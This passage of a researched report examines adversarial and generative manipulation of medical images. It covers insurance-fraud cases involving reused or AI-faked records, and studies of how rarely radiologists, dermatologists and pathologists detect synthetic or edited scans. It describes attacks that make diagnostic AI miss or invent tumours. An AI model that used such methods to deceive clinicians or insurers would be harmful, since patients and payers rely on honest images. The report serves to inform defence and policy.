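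The other reply, in Finlayson's FAQ, is that doctors may have technical, legal and moral reasons not to submit an obviously fake image. He thinks many would be comfortable with something subtler, such as rotating a photograph or choosing the most favourable of several. This seems plausible, but it does little to explain why a doctor would add adversarial noise. The *Science* article calls deliberately adding such noise "overt fraud", so a doctor who wouldn't send in another patient's photograph would probably refuse to add noise too. A doctor without such scruples can commit ordinary billing fraud. So if doctors do start manipulating images for insurers' AI, they are more likely to begin by choosing camera angles and favourable photographs than by adding calculated noise.

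### Should health care act before the fraud appears?

Finlayson and colleagues present this as a question of timing. They borrow the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers left many problems for users to solve later. Acting early could make medical AI harder to manipulate, but it could also commit hospitals to expensive rules based on a wrong guess about how attackers will behave.

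The *Science* article opposes holding back every vulnerable AI system, because patients would lose the benefits and a complete technical solution isn't close. It recommends smaller steps, such as extending the rules for US hospital laboratories to cover protection against manipulated data.

Hospitals change slowly, which is a good reason to start on defenses early. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a 1978 edition of the standard disease codes, although a newer one had come out in 1990. Early defenses would also be easier to justify if they caught ordinary fraud. For example, a check for reused X-rays is useful even if nobody ever submits a perturbed one.

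### Motives other than money

Mirsky and colleagues list many other reasons to alter a scan, including sabotaging a competitor's research, taking someone's job, and committing terrorism or murder. In one example, an attacker adds cancer to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws from an election. A suspicious nodule can lead to months of follow-up scans, and the uncertainty alone might be enough to make the candidate withdraw, even if doctors never treat the false cancer.

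Most of these attackers have easier options. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," Finlayson told Axios. Someone who erased a tumour from a victim's scan would need the victim to have cancer already, and would have to hope that no later scan or symptom revealed the tumour. In his FAQ, Finlayson compares the danger to that of pacemaker hacking, which had been possible for more than a decade, though few people had seemed motivated to do it.

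Extortion is more plausible because it doesn't require a particular patient or diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a criminal could alter a few of a hospital's scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. Criminals can already extort hospitals by locking their files, which is simpler, but a hospital can restore locked files from a backup. It can't use a backup to correct altered scans until it knows when the changes began. The criminal might not have to alter any scans, since a hospital that can't tell which scans are genuine would have to take the threat seriously.

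## Have altered scans been used in real fraud?

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". As far as public records show, that is still true in December 2026. A US court has convicted a man who passed off the same X-rays as those of different patients, and prosecutors have charged other people with using AI to fake medical records and voice recordings. But there seems to be no public case of a claim backed by an AI-generated scan, or of a perturbation aimed at an insurer's software.

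News of a "faked scan" needs careful reading because the phrase can mean different things. 新浪网's *马上评｜CT、病历都敢造假，如此骗保刑责不能少* (2026), a commentary on an insurance fraud in Inner Mongolia, mentions faked CT scans in its headline, which could mean copied scans, edited scans or scans that nobody ever took.

### Genuine images of the wrong patient

Thomas O'Lear ran an Ohio company that took X-rays in nursing homes. From 2013 to 2017 he billed US public insurance programmes for thousands of X-ray services that his company never provided, including about 151 for patients who had already died, according to *President of Radiology Services Company Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, 2022). When one of the insurers audited him, he forged order forms and radiologists' reports and supplied X-ray images to go with them. He reused the same image, sometimes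 as several images of one patient and sometimes as images of different patients. A jury convicted him in April 2022, according to *President of Ohio portable x-ray firm gets 15-year prison term* (AuntMinnie, 2022). He had billed about $3.7 million and received about $2 million.

O'Lear needed the images only to cover up a billing fraud after an insurer became suspicious. This fits the first step in the escalation that Finlayson and colleagues predicted, in which fraudsters who have to produce an image use someone else's.

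Staff at Hongqiao Hospital, a private hospital in Wuxi, China, allegedly used copies of real patients' scans to support insurance claims for invented hospital stays. *Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud* (Wang, 2024) summarizes the findings of the National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs China's state health insurance. The hospital used free check-ups to persuade insured people to pose as inpatients. A doctor invented a stay to suit each person's health, and an ultrasound technician copied matching images from a database of real patients' results. Each invented stay brought in 5,000 to 8,000 yuan. The Administration found that the hospital had misused nearly 22.3 million yuan ($3.16 million), about half of it through fabricated records, and police detained 24 suspects. The Nanjinger's *Wuxi Hospital Shut Down and 15 Investigated as Criminals in Insurance Fraud* adds that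 several patients had almost identical CT images, and that one machine had supposedly done two MRI scans within a minute.

A diagnostic AI would have been little help against the Wuxi scheme. The technician picked images that matched the invented illness, so software that checked only whether the image showed the illness would have correctly detected it.

Even a genuine image of the right patient can be used for fraud. Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist, showed patients X-rays of their own teeth and told them that a harmless line or spot was a fracture or decay, according to MyJoyOnline's *Dentist found guilty of intentionally damaging patients teeth to make more money*. A court convicted him on five counts of healthcare fraud. He had also damaged healthy teeth on purpose. Checking the image file could not expose this, because an X-ray taken afterwards would accurately show a damaged tooth.

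### Scans edited by hand

Clear cases of someone retouching the anatomy in a scan to support a claim are hard to find. Some may well exist, since photo-editing software is decades old and a short announcement of a conviction may not explain how a document was faked. For example, prosecutors wrote that O'Lear "falsified x-ray images", but the only method they described was re-use. Passing off one patient's X-ray as another's usually means changing the name or date attached to it, not the image itself.

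China's state insurer evidently thinks hand-edited scans are worth looking for. In 2026 it co-hosted a contest for AI that reads medical images. Under the rules in 国家医保局's *全国医保影像 AI 识图大赛公告（更新版）* (2026), every entry had to distinguish scans of real people from scans of fake bodies (presumably the dummies engineers use to test scanners) and of things that aren't human. It also had to spot repeated images and images spliced from several others. An entry that failed either test could not advance, however good it was at finding tumours. The organizers gave no examples of actual fraud, so the rules are evidence of the insurer's concern but not of how often such fraud happens. They don't explicitly mention AI-generated or perturbed images.

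### AI-generated evidence

Fraudsters have used AI to fake other kinds of medical evidence. In February 2026, two Pennsylvania men pleaded guilty to defrauding a Minnesota housing programme, funded through public health insurance, of about $3.5 million. When insurance companies questioned their claims, the men used AI to create fake records, according to HHS OIG's *Fraud Tourists Plead Guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid Fraud* (2026). *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes a June 2025 case in which US prosecutors charged two executives of Pakistani marketing companies with using AI to make recordings of patients seeming to accept medical products. The executives allegedly sold these recordings along with stolen patient data, which supported about $703 million in false claims.

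The two men in the Minnesota case were in much the same position as O'Lear, because an insurer had started asking for proof. The GPT-4o study publicized by RSNA suggests that a chatbot could probably have made a convincing X-ray if the insurer had asked for one. Fraudsters can therefore generate fake scans, and some have a need for them, but no one seems to have been prosecuted over a generated scan.

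Insurers' figures don't show whether altered scans have been used in fraud, because they mostly concern cars, homes and paperwork. The British insurer Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). That total includes claims that didn't involve AI, as well as claims from brands Aviva had acquired from another insurer, Direct Line. The examples involving AI were faked car accidents, altered documents and exaggerated damage. Aviva benefits if would-be fraudsters expect it to catch them.

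Other warnings come from companies that sell protection. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* promotes the company's software for detecting generated images and gives the example of an insurer that received a surge of fake receipts. Pindrop, which sells voice authentication to health insurers, told Recamara that it had customers with 15,000 automated calls in a couple of months. The calls were not insurance claims and did not involve scans. *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors* (Baluch, 2026) calls AI-generated image fraud "an exploding trend" in a caption, but the picture above it shows a damaged car.

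Cars and receipts may have come first because images of them are harder to check than medical scans. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that many companies now accept a picture in place of the thing itself. A policyholder's photograph of a dented door may be the only record of the dent. A scan can normally be checked against the hospital's archived copy, the report and the appointment record, and the patient could be scanned again.

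### Where payers let AI read images

Someone can use a perturbation to defraud a payer only if the payer uses AI to analyze the image. So far, this could happen mainly in dental insurance, where software such as Overjet's already approves some claims automatically and payers may need a clinician to review only the denials.

AI is also spreading in prior authorization, where a patient needs the insurer's approval before treatment. Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65, is testing this use of AI in six states. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful narrowing of the spinal canal. Medicare refused to cover a steroid injection that was part of his planned procedure. His doctors sent more documentation and tried twice more, and after the third refusal Magnuson learned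 that AI had made the decision.

When Medicare announced the pilot in 2025, it promised that licensed clinicians would make the final decision to refuse a request. A clinician may have signed off on the software's recommendation in Magnuson's case, but it looked to Magnuson as though no person had been involved. The promise covered only refusals, while most fraud schemes aimed at insurers depend on a wrongful approval. It isn't clear whether the pilot's software examines scans or only written records. If it reads only the records, perturbing an MRI scan would not affect its recommendation.

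China may soon offer a much larger target. Its state insurer covers 1.33 billion people and had gathered 366 million index records of medical images by April 2026, according to Guo in *China to Host Global AI Medical Imaging Contest*. Under a pricing rule from November 2024, public hospitals must either upload radiology images in a form the insurer can check or charge 5 yuan less for the examination. In *一张CT背后的“5元钱变革*, 付 (2026), writing from the insurer's data centre, argues that whoever pays for a treatment has a right to the data as proof.

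The insurer wants AI to help with the checking. *AI赋能医保影像 推动“人工智能+健康”创新发展* (黄 and 彭, 2026) quotes a hospital vice-president who said the contest's intended use in insurance was to verify that images are authentic. In 新华网's *新华智见丨让算法从赛场走向诊室* (2026), one finalist, the doctor Liang Hengzhang, explains that his team's mammogram software would flag images that look non-human, spliced or repeated, and insurance staff would then review them by hand. Liang insists that the software should provide clues and leave the conclusions to people.

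That arrangement protects an honest hospital from a false accusation, but it does less to stop a fraudster, who only has to avoid being flagged. Staff couldn't look at every case, because hospitals and clinics in Guangxi, the region that hosted the contest, have uploaded 17.76 million of them to the region's imaging archive since March. The contest ended only in November, so this is a plan for how insurers might use the winning entries and doesn't show that they already do.

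### What the absence of cases can show

The known frauds came to light through clues outside the images themselves. O'Lear had billed for dead patients and used the same image under several names. China Daily reported that a radiologist in Wuxi noticed records that contained a diagnosis but no images or examination bar codes. In Minnesota, the insurers were already asking questions when the AI-generated records appeared.

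US investigators' data tools work in a similar way. Medicare's tools look for unusual billing patterns, such as sudden spikes, according to *Medicare* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. They helped officials suspend payments to 15 providers that had allegedly billed more than $4 billion for urinary catheters they never supplied. The first prosecution from the Justice Department's new data centre for health care fraud also concerned false bills, in this case $67 million for behavioural health care that nobody provided, according to Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026).

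The melanoma scheme would leave far fewer clues. The dermatologist sees a real patient, photographs a real mole and removes it, so the appointment, the photograph and the bill are all consistent. A reviewer without the original file has nothing to compare the photograph with. The laboratory's slide of the removed mole could still show that it was benign, but that wouldn't prove fraud, because honest dermatologists also remove some moles that turn out to be benign.

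Even if investigators caught her, they might never discover the perturbation. They could use the laboratory slides to prove that the operations were unnecessary, as was possible in the Florida dermatologist's case, without checking the photographs for calculated noise. A case that the public record describes as ordinary billing fraud could therefore have involved a perturbation.

How much the silence shows depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose there have been n separate schemes, and each had a probability d of becoming public by now. The chance that none has become public is:

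P(no public case) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If each scheme had a 20% chance of being discovered, 14 schemes would all stay hidden only about 4% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that fewer than 14 exist. If the chance were 1%, 100 schemes would all stay hidden 37% of the time, and about 300 would all stay hidden 5% of the time. Nobody knows the actual chance of discovery. It is evidently high enough for some cases of re-used X-rays to surface, but it could be very low for careful perturbations of borderline images.

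The U.S. Department of Justice's *2026 National HCF Case Summaries* (2026) includes prosecutors' allegations that one group submitted $1.2 billion in false claims in two and a half years. A perturbation scheme anywhere near that size would probably show up in the billing data, and it would need accomplices who might talk, as a doctor at the Wuxi hospital did. The absence of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence against a large trade in perturbed images, but weak evidence against a few clinics quietly altering a few photographs each.

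The lack of reported attacks is an even weaker guide to the future. For most of the period since 2019, few payers had image-reading software worth fooling, so one would expect no attacks whether or not clinics were willing to try. The lack of reports would be stronger evidence if insurers regularly compared a random sample of submitted images with the clinics' original files and published the results, even when they found nothing.

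## Can clinicians tell that an image has been altered?

Clinicians who aren't expecting a fake rarely notice one. When they know that some images are fake, their average accuracy in telling fake from genuine is usually between 50% (chance) and 75%. They also start to mistake genuine images for fakes, which would be a bigger problem in a hospital than in an experiment because nearly all of a hospital's images are genuine.

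This evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians look at a fixed set of images and researchers score their answers. The fakes in these studies were all content edits or wholly synthetic images, and none carried an imperceptible perturbation. Zhou and colleagues distinguish their edited mammograms from images with that kind of noise. CT-GAN adds noise to its edits, but this is ordinary random noise meant to hide the blur from resizing. People's judgments of perturbed images come only from smaller exercises, such as the interns' ratings of MedFocusLeak's images.

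### When nobody mentions fakes

In the first of two trials, Mirsky and colleagues gave three radiologists 80 complete lung scans to diagnose. CT-GAN had added nodules to 30 of the scans and removed every nodule from another 30. The remaining 20 were unaltered, and half of them showed cancer. The radiologists, who had two, five and seven years of experience, didn't know the purpose of the trial or that anyone had altered the scans. They spent about ten minutes on each one. The researchers also ran the same scans through the cancer-detection network that had won the $1 million competition.

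| Scans | Result counted | Three radiologists | Screening AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules added | Cancer reported | 89 of 90 readings (98.9%) | 30 of 30 |
| Nodules removed | No cancer reported | 81 of 90 readings (90.0%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| Untouched, with cancer | Cancer reported | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| Untouched, without cancer | No cancer reported | 30 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |

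The radiologists read the untouched scans almost perfectly, so carelessness doesn't explain why the altered ones misled them. They agreed that all of the added nodules needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. The nodules seemed more malignant to the more experienced radiologists. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise where CT-GAN had removed a nodule.

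The paper's introduction reports that the attack deceived the radiologists 99% of the time for added cancer and 94% for removed cancer, while its results section gives 99.2% and 95.8%. The two figures for added cancer are compatible, because the radiologists alone were wrong in 89 of 90 readings (99%), and including the AI makes it 119 of 120 (99.2%). But neither figure for removal matches the table of detailed results, which gives 90% for the radiologists when counted by patient. They missed 174 of 183 removed nodules, or 95.1%, which is closer. The count by patient seems more useful, because a radiologist who still sees one suspicious nodule will order more tests. Removal therefore worked well, but less often than the introduction and results section suggest.

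The GPT-4o study that RSNA publicized, Tordjman (2026), included more radiologists, with 17 from 12 centres in six countries. They had up to 40 years of experience, and the study used 264 X-rays in all. In the first phase, the radiologists rated the technical quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave a diagnosis for each. They didn't know that GPT-4o had generated 77 of these images. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven of the 17 said that some of the images were AI-generated.

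Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed that some of the X-rays were fake. Some reports mistakenly present this figure as the radiologists' accuracy. The other ten had examined 77 fakes without suspecting anything. According to JUCM, a journal for urgent-care clinicians, the radiologists were about 92% accurate at diagnosing what the X-rays showed, whether fake or genuine.

Both experiments made the fakes easier to notice than they would be in practice, where a radiologist might see only one a year. Three-quarters of the lung scans and half of the X-rays were altered, so an observant reader had many chances to see the same flaw more than once.

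### After a warning

Mirsky and colleagues then told the same three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists had to say which nodules were real, which were fake, and where CT-GAN had removed one. In the detailed results, they recognized the removal in only two of 30 judgements about places where a nodule had been. They also reported a removal at 5 of 23 untouched places. The paper puts their accuracy for removals at 39%, but that average includes the untouched places they judged correctly.

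The published rates for this trial are also inconsistent. The introduction says the warned radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer, but the results section gives 70% and 90%. With only seven added nodules and three radiologists, the difference between 60% and 70% is about two answers.

The introduction's figures correspond to 9 and 13 of 15 patient readings, so they may be counts of patients, while those in the results section are counts of nodules. Either way, the warning helped much more with added nodules than with removed ones. This makes sense because clinicians can examine an added nodule, whereas a good removal leaves only ordinary tissue.

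One radiologist had noticed a recurring pattern that revealed several of the added nodules. Mirsky and colleagues showed the same radiologist ten scans altered by a cruder method, in which a program pastes a tumour from one patient's scan into another's, and ten scans with genuine cancer. The radiologist identified all ten pasted tumours from clues such as cut-off airways and mismatched noise, but also called three of the genuine cancers fake. This result supports the argument that an attacker needs to redraw the tissue, although it comes from one reader and doesn't cover skilled retouching by hand.

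Later studies used many more scans. In *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024), four radiologists each judged 240 CT scans per organ for three organs. Half of the scans contained synthetic tumours. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 77%, depending on the radiologist and the organ, and two radiologists mistook more than 60% of the synthetic tumours for real ones.

*Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) tested whether one radiologist could distinguish 50 real lung nodules from 50 synthetic ones. The radiologist's accuracy was 66% when judging the nodules up close and 56% with the full scan available, which might have revealed nodules in unlikely places. With a single reader the drop could be chance, but there was no sign that the extra context helped.

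In the second phase of Tordjman's study, the radiologists knew that some images were fake and had to pick them out. Their accuracy averaged 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. In a third phase, they judged 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, and averaged 70%. The difference between 75% and 70% may be due to chance. RSNA's press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of individual accuracy on the RoentGen images, but the study's abstract gives those numbers as the margin of uncertainty around the average, so individual readers may have varied more. Cronshaw and Williams got a similar result with a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to radiology, judging by AuntMinnie's headline, *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*.

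Four chat models were tested on the same task. On the GPT-4o images, GPT-4o itself was 85% accurate, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. Even GPT-4o missed some of the images it had generated. On the RoentGen images, the four models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%.

### Mammograms that also fooled the AI

Zhou and colleagues tested the same altered mammograms on an AI and on radiologists. They trained one GAN to insert cancerous-looking tissue into cancer-free mammograms and another to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. They measured the effect on the AI using only images it had classified correctly before the edit.

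| Edit | Images the AI had classified correctly | Edited versions that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 | 42 (95.5%) |
| Cancer inserted | 319 | 209 (65.5%) |
| Total | 363 | 251 (69.1%) |

The AI was better at sorting the edited images into their false categories (AUC 0.94) than at sorting the originals into their true ones (AUC 0.82). This may be because the GANs learned to draw especially typical examples of cancerous and healthy tissue. But the researchers tested only one AI, which they had built themselves, and they developed both it and the GANs with mammograms from the same medical centre. An attacker who had to use images from elsewhere might do worse.

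Five breast-imaging specialists judged whether each mammogram was real or said they were unsure. They didn't make diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how often the fakes would have changed a radiologist's diagnosis. They began with 100 mammograms that they knew were genuine. The researchers then gave them 100 more genuine ones without saying whether any were fake, and individual readers accepted between 53% and 92% of them as real.

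The five readers then reviewed 436 mammograms, half of them fake. They caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and their overall accuracy ranged from 53% to 82%. Taking longer didn't seem to help, since the two who spent the most time had the lowest overall accuracy.

All the mammograms were smaller than the originals, which measured up to 4,096 by 3,328 pixels. Radiologists would normally see more detail, but it is unclear whether that would help them spot the fakes. Two of the readers also judged even smaller versions. One caught 61% of the fakes at that size, compared with 29% at the larger size, while the other caught 31%, compared with 51%.

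### Newer image generators

OpenAI and Google have released better image generators since GPT-4o. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who attacked the pathology models.) They took the findings from 320 real reports of an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. For each report, they asked each model to produce one matching X-ray from the text alone and another by using the text to add the disease to a normal X-ray from a person of the same sex and similar age.

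Four radiologists then judged these 1,280 fakes, mixed with the 320 real X-rays of the same diseases. They caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real X-rays. The last column of the table averages the share of fakes caught and the share of real X-rays accepted, so it can be compared with the accuracy figures in Tordjman's study, where half the images were fake.

| How the model made the fake | Fakes caught | Average of fakes caught and real images accepted |
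|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2, text only | 48.7% | 70.6% |
| gpt-image-2, starting from a normal X-ray | 30.2% | 61.3% |
| Gemini, text only | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini, starting from a normal X-ray | 37.8% | 65.1% |

The text-only fakes were about as hard to recognize as the older ones from GPT-4o and RoentGen, which radiologists judged with 75% and 70% accuracy. This comparison is rough because the studies had different readers and images, but it suggests that the newer models are not the main reason these fakes were so convincing. Starting from a real X-ray made a bigger difference. The model then has to generate only the disease, because the ribs, camera angle and image grain come from the real X-ray.

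This also makes the method more useful for fraud. Wang and colleagues warn that people could turn their own normal X-rays into evidence of an illness for an insurance or disability claim.

Radiologists did much better when they could compare an edited X-ray with a real one. The researchers took the edited X-rays that each radiologist had missed and paired each with a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake 79% of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84% for Gemini, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, they knew that exactly one X-ray in each pair was fake, and radiologists rarely have a matched pair to compare at work.

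The radiologists may have caught a larger share of the fakes in the main test than they would in practice, because four in five images were fake and they knew they were looking for fakes. But they saw cropped copies instead of the original hospital files, which may have hidden some clues.

### Skin photographs and tissue samples

Dermatologists do no better than radiologists at telling fake images from real ones. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, two dermatologists, both co-authors, tried to tell 100 real close-ups of melanomas from 100 made by a GAN. The first was right 71% of the time, catching 91% of the fakes but accepting only 51% of the real images. The second was right 62% of the time and erred more often in the other direction, catching 54% of the fakes and accepting 70% of the real images. A diagnostic AI classified 83.3%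 of the fakes as melanoma, compared with 98.8% of the real melanomas.

In *Modifying the severity and appearance of psoriasis using deep learning*, three dermatologists did even worse. They correctly identified 60% of the real images and 50% of the generated ones, barely better than guessing. The images were only 256 by 256 pixels, so there was little detail to examine.

Pathologists' accuracy at telling synthetic images from real ones has been close to chance. *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025) reports an accuracy of around 50% on samples of lymph node, prostate and various cancers. In *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals*, four pathologists looked at 80 small images of kidney cancer, half of them synthetic. They couldn't tell which were real, yet they graded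 the cancer with 92% accuracy across the real and synthetic images, measured against the grades given by the researchers' own model.

However, these tests used small patches of tissue rather than complete synthetic slides, whose parts would also need to fit together.

*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024), the largest study in this area, tested 816 people on eight real and eight synthetic images of mouse kidney. The 526 "experts" classified an average of 69.3% of the images correctly, compared with 54.5% for the 290 others, and ten experts got every image right. But the experts were mainly undergraduates who had studied tissue images before, so the study is less relevant to pathologists than its title implies. It is more informative about how few images an attacker needs. When Stable Diffusion was trained on three real images,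 its fakes were easier to classify than the real images, but when it was trained on 15, they were harder.

### Does experience help?

Familiarity with the type of image seems to help, as it did for Hartung and colleagues' students. In Tordjman's study, radiologists who specialize in bones and joints were significantly better at recognizing fakes than other radiologists. Years of practice made no difference in that study, and they didn't predict success with the mammograms either, where the reader with 14 years of experience caught the fewest fakes and the one with seven years caught the most.

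One study found that less experienced dermatologists were better at spotting a fake image. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four photographs of faces with vitiligo, a disease that causes white patches on the skin. ChatGPT-5 had generated one of them. Eight of the nine residents, who were still in training, identified it, compared with eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists. All three of the leading vitiligo specialists who took part thought it was real.

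The answers on the three genuine photographs make it less likely that this result reflects a special talent among residents. The published accuracy figures imply that residents rejected genuine photographs in 12 of 27 judgments, and experienced dermatologists did so in 40 of 66. The experienced group was more likely to call a genuine photograph fake than to identify the actual fake. The test included only one fake, so something peculiar to that picture could explain the whole difference between the groups. Shapiro and colleagues also point out that the residents were younger and may have been more familiar with digital images.

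When the researchers revealed which photograph was fake and asked which details showed this, all three specialists pointed out that the eyebrows and beard had kept their colour inside the white patches, where vitiligo usually turns hair white. None of the residents mentioned this. The specialists knew enough to identify the fake but had used that knowledge only to recognize the disease.

### Does training help?

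Zhou and colleagues tried to train their five readers to spot fakes. Each reader studied 100 examples that showed, side by side, a real mammogram, its fake version and the difference between them, with no further explanation. They then judged 440 new mammograms, half of them fake.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes caught before | Fakes caught after | Real images accepted before | Real images accepted after |
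|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more fakes but rejected even more real images, so she had mostly become more suspicious. Reader 1 lost accuracy on real images and caught almost no additional fakes. Reader 4 stayed the same, and Reader 5 caught far fewer fakes than before.

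Zhou and colleagues are more positive, writing that the training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no downside, and that some false alarms are acceptable if readers miss fewer fakes. The table doesn't support the first claim, since the group as a whole caught 3 percentage points more fakes but also rejected 5 points more real images. However, this was a short session without a teacher, so it is weak evidence of what a proper course could achieve.

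Practice may help clinicians recognise fake images. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists judging synthetic images of blood flow in the heart did no better than chance at first, but their accuracy rose by about 20% on a second attempt. None had heard of GANs beforehand. Tordjman's group has published its fakes with an online quiz so that other radiologists can practise. However, clinicians who learn to recognise images from one generator may not recognise those from another.

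### What gives a fake away

The clues vary by type of image. Besides smooth bones and symmetrical lungs, the GPT-4o X-rays had blood vessels that were too uniform. The vitiligo photograph had a rectangular block of colour on the nose and a ruler-straight white stripe down the face. Among the newer chest X-rays, readers caught fakes showing collapsed lungs most often, at 55%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble drawing the thin line at the edge of the lung, though they didn't ask readers which clues they had noticed.

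Synthetic tissue can also look too perfect, with even staining and none of the small flaws that come from cutting and preparing a real sample. The pathologists who saw such images rated them higher for quality than real ones, so clinicians may not find the lack of flaws suspicious.

Visible clues also become rarer as image generators improve. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognized nearly all the fakes from an older type of GAN but missed more than three-quarters of those from diffusion models. An attacker can reduce the clues further by generating many images and using only the best. The melanoma researchers were similarly selective when they rejected one GAN because about 60% of its images had a visible grid pattern.

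Removing a lesion leaves the fewest clues that an image has been altered. Even when part of the lesion remains, as probably happened in some of the images in Gurram and colleagues' experiment, a reader who notices it detects the disease but not the tampering.

### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the images in most of these studies were fake. In a hospital, fakes would be extremely rare, which changes what a suspicion is worth. The chance that a flagged image really is fake is:

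P(fake | flagged) = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Here s is the share of fakes that the reader flags, f is the share of genuine images she flags by mistake, and r is the share of all images that are fake. Before training, Reader 1 in the mammogram study flagged 29% of the fakes. She also failed to accept 6% of the genuine images as genuine, though she may have marked a few of these "unsure" rather than fake. Half the images in that test were fake, so a flag from her would have been right 83% of the time.

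If one image in 1,000 is fake, 100,000 images include 100 fakes, and she flags 29 of them. She also flags 5,994 of the 99,900 genuine images. Only 29 of her 6,023 flags are right, or about one in 200.

If she read 100 images a day, she would raise about six false alarms daily. She would catch about one fake every seven weeks of work and miss more than two for each one she caught. She would probably stop reporting her suspicions long before she caught one. Mirsky and colleagues expected the same of their radiologists, who had little confidence in their answers even after the warning.

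Most of the other readers' flags would also be wrong. For the four radiologists who judged the newer chest X-rays, about one flag in 170 would be right. Training would have made Reader 1's flags less reliable, because her false-alarm rate rose to 15%, and only one flag in 500 would then be right. Reader 3 did best because she rejected almost no genuine mammograms before training. If her true false-alarm rate was 0.5%, one in 15 of her flags would be right, though she would still miss two-thirds of the fakes.

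Nobody knows how many medical images are fake, and the true rate may be far below one in 1,000. If it were one in a million, only about one in 200,000 of Reader 1's flags would be right. But if an insurer already suspected a clinic, and one in ten of the clinic's images were fake, about a third of the flags would be right, which would be reason enough to ask the clinic for the original files.

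## Does a clinician's review of the AI's findings protect the patient?

A clinician's review protects some patients, but not reliably. If an attacker has fooled only the AI, a clinician can still see the correct findings in the image and overrule the AI. In experiments, though, clinicians who saw the AI's wrong answer often accepted it, even on images they had read correctly without AI. If the attacker has changed the anatomy in the image, a clinician who reads it without the AI will probably get it wrong too.

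### What a second look can reveal

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a tumour, but a perturbation makes the AI report the image as normal. The tumour is still visible, so a radiologist who ignores the AI's answer is as likely to find it as in the unaltered image. This is why Zhou and colleagues expected experts to catch this kind of attack.

If an attacker has erased a tumour with a generative model, looking longer or asking a colleague won't help much, because everyone sees the same altered image. In the CT-GAN trial, radiologists who didn't suspect tampering accepted almost every edit. Clinicians need evidence from outside the image to detect the change.

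An earlier scan might show a tumour that was removed from the current one. A second view can also help, because a mammography exam normally includes two views of each breast and a real mass often shows up in both. Zhou and colleagues' GAN altered one image at a time, so a false mass in one view might have no match in the other. Their reader study didn't test whether comparing the two views would expose the manipulation.

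The patient's symptoms, a repeat scan or a biopsy can also contradict a false image. These checks work much better against an added tumour than an erased one, because clinicians have less reason to order tests when they can't see a tumour. A suspicious mole is tested by removing it, so the laboratory can find that it was benign only after the patient has had the operation.

A clinician's review can protect the patient only if the clinician is honest. In the melanoma scheme, the dermatologist alters the photograph herself, so only a reviewer at the insurer could protect the patient.

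### Experiments with wrong advice

To test whether clinicians overrule a mistaken AI, researchers usually show them genuine images with wrong answers from a real or simulated AI. None of the wrong-advice experiments described here used an adversarial image. This matters less for imperceptible perturbations, because the clinician would still see an image that looks unchanged, accompanied by a wrong answer. However, the experiments did not include an attacker who chooses which answers to corrupt.

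Pal and colleagues had a clinician read their adversarial X-rays, and the clinician usually reached the same diagnosis as before. They don't mention showing the clinician the AI's wrong answers, and they write that several radiologists should repeat the assessment.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from an AI, though one of the researchers had chosen it. The verdict was wrong for 12 patients. The analysis left out one radiologist who didn't fully believe the cover story.

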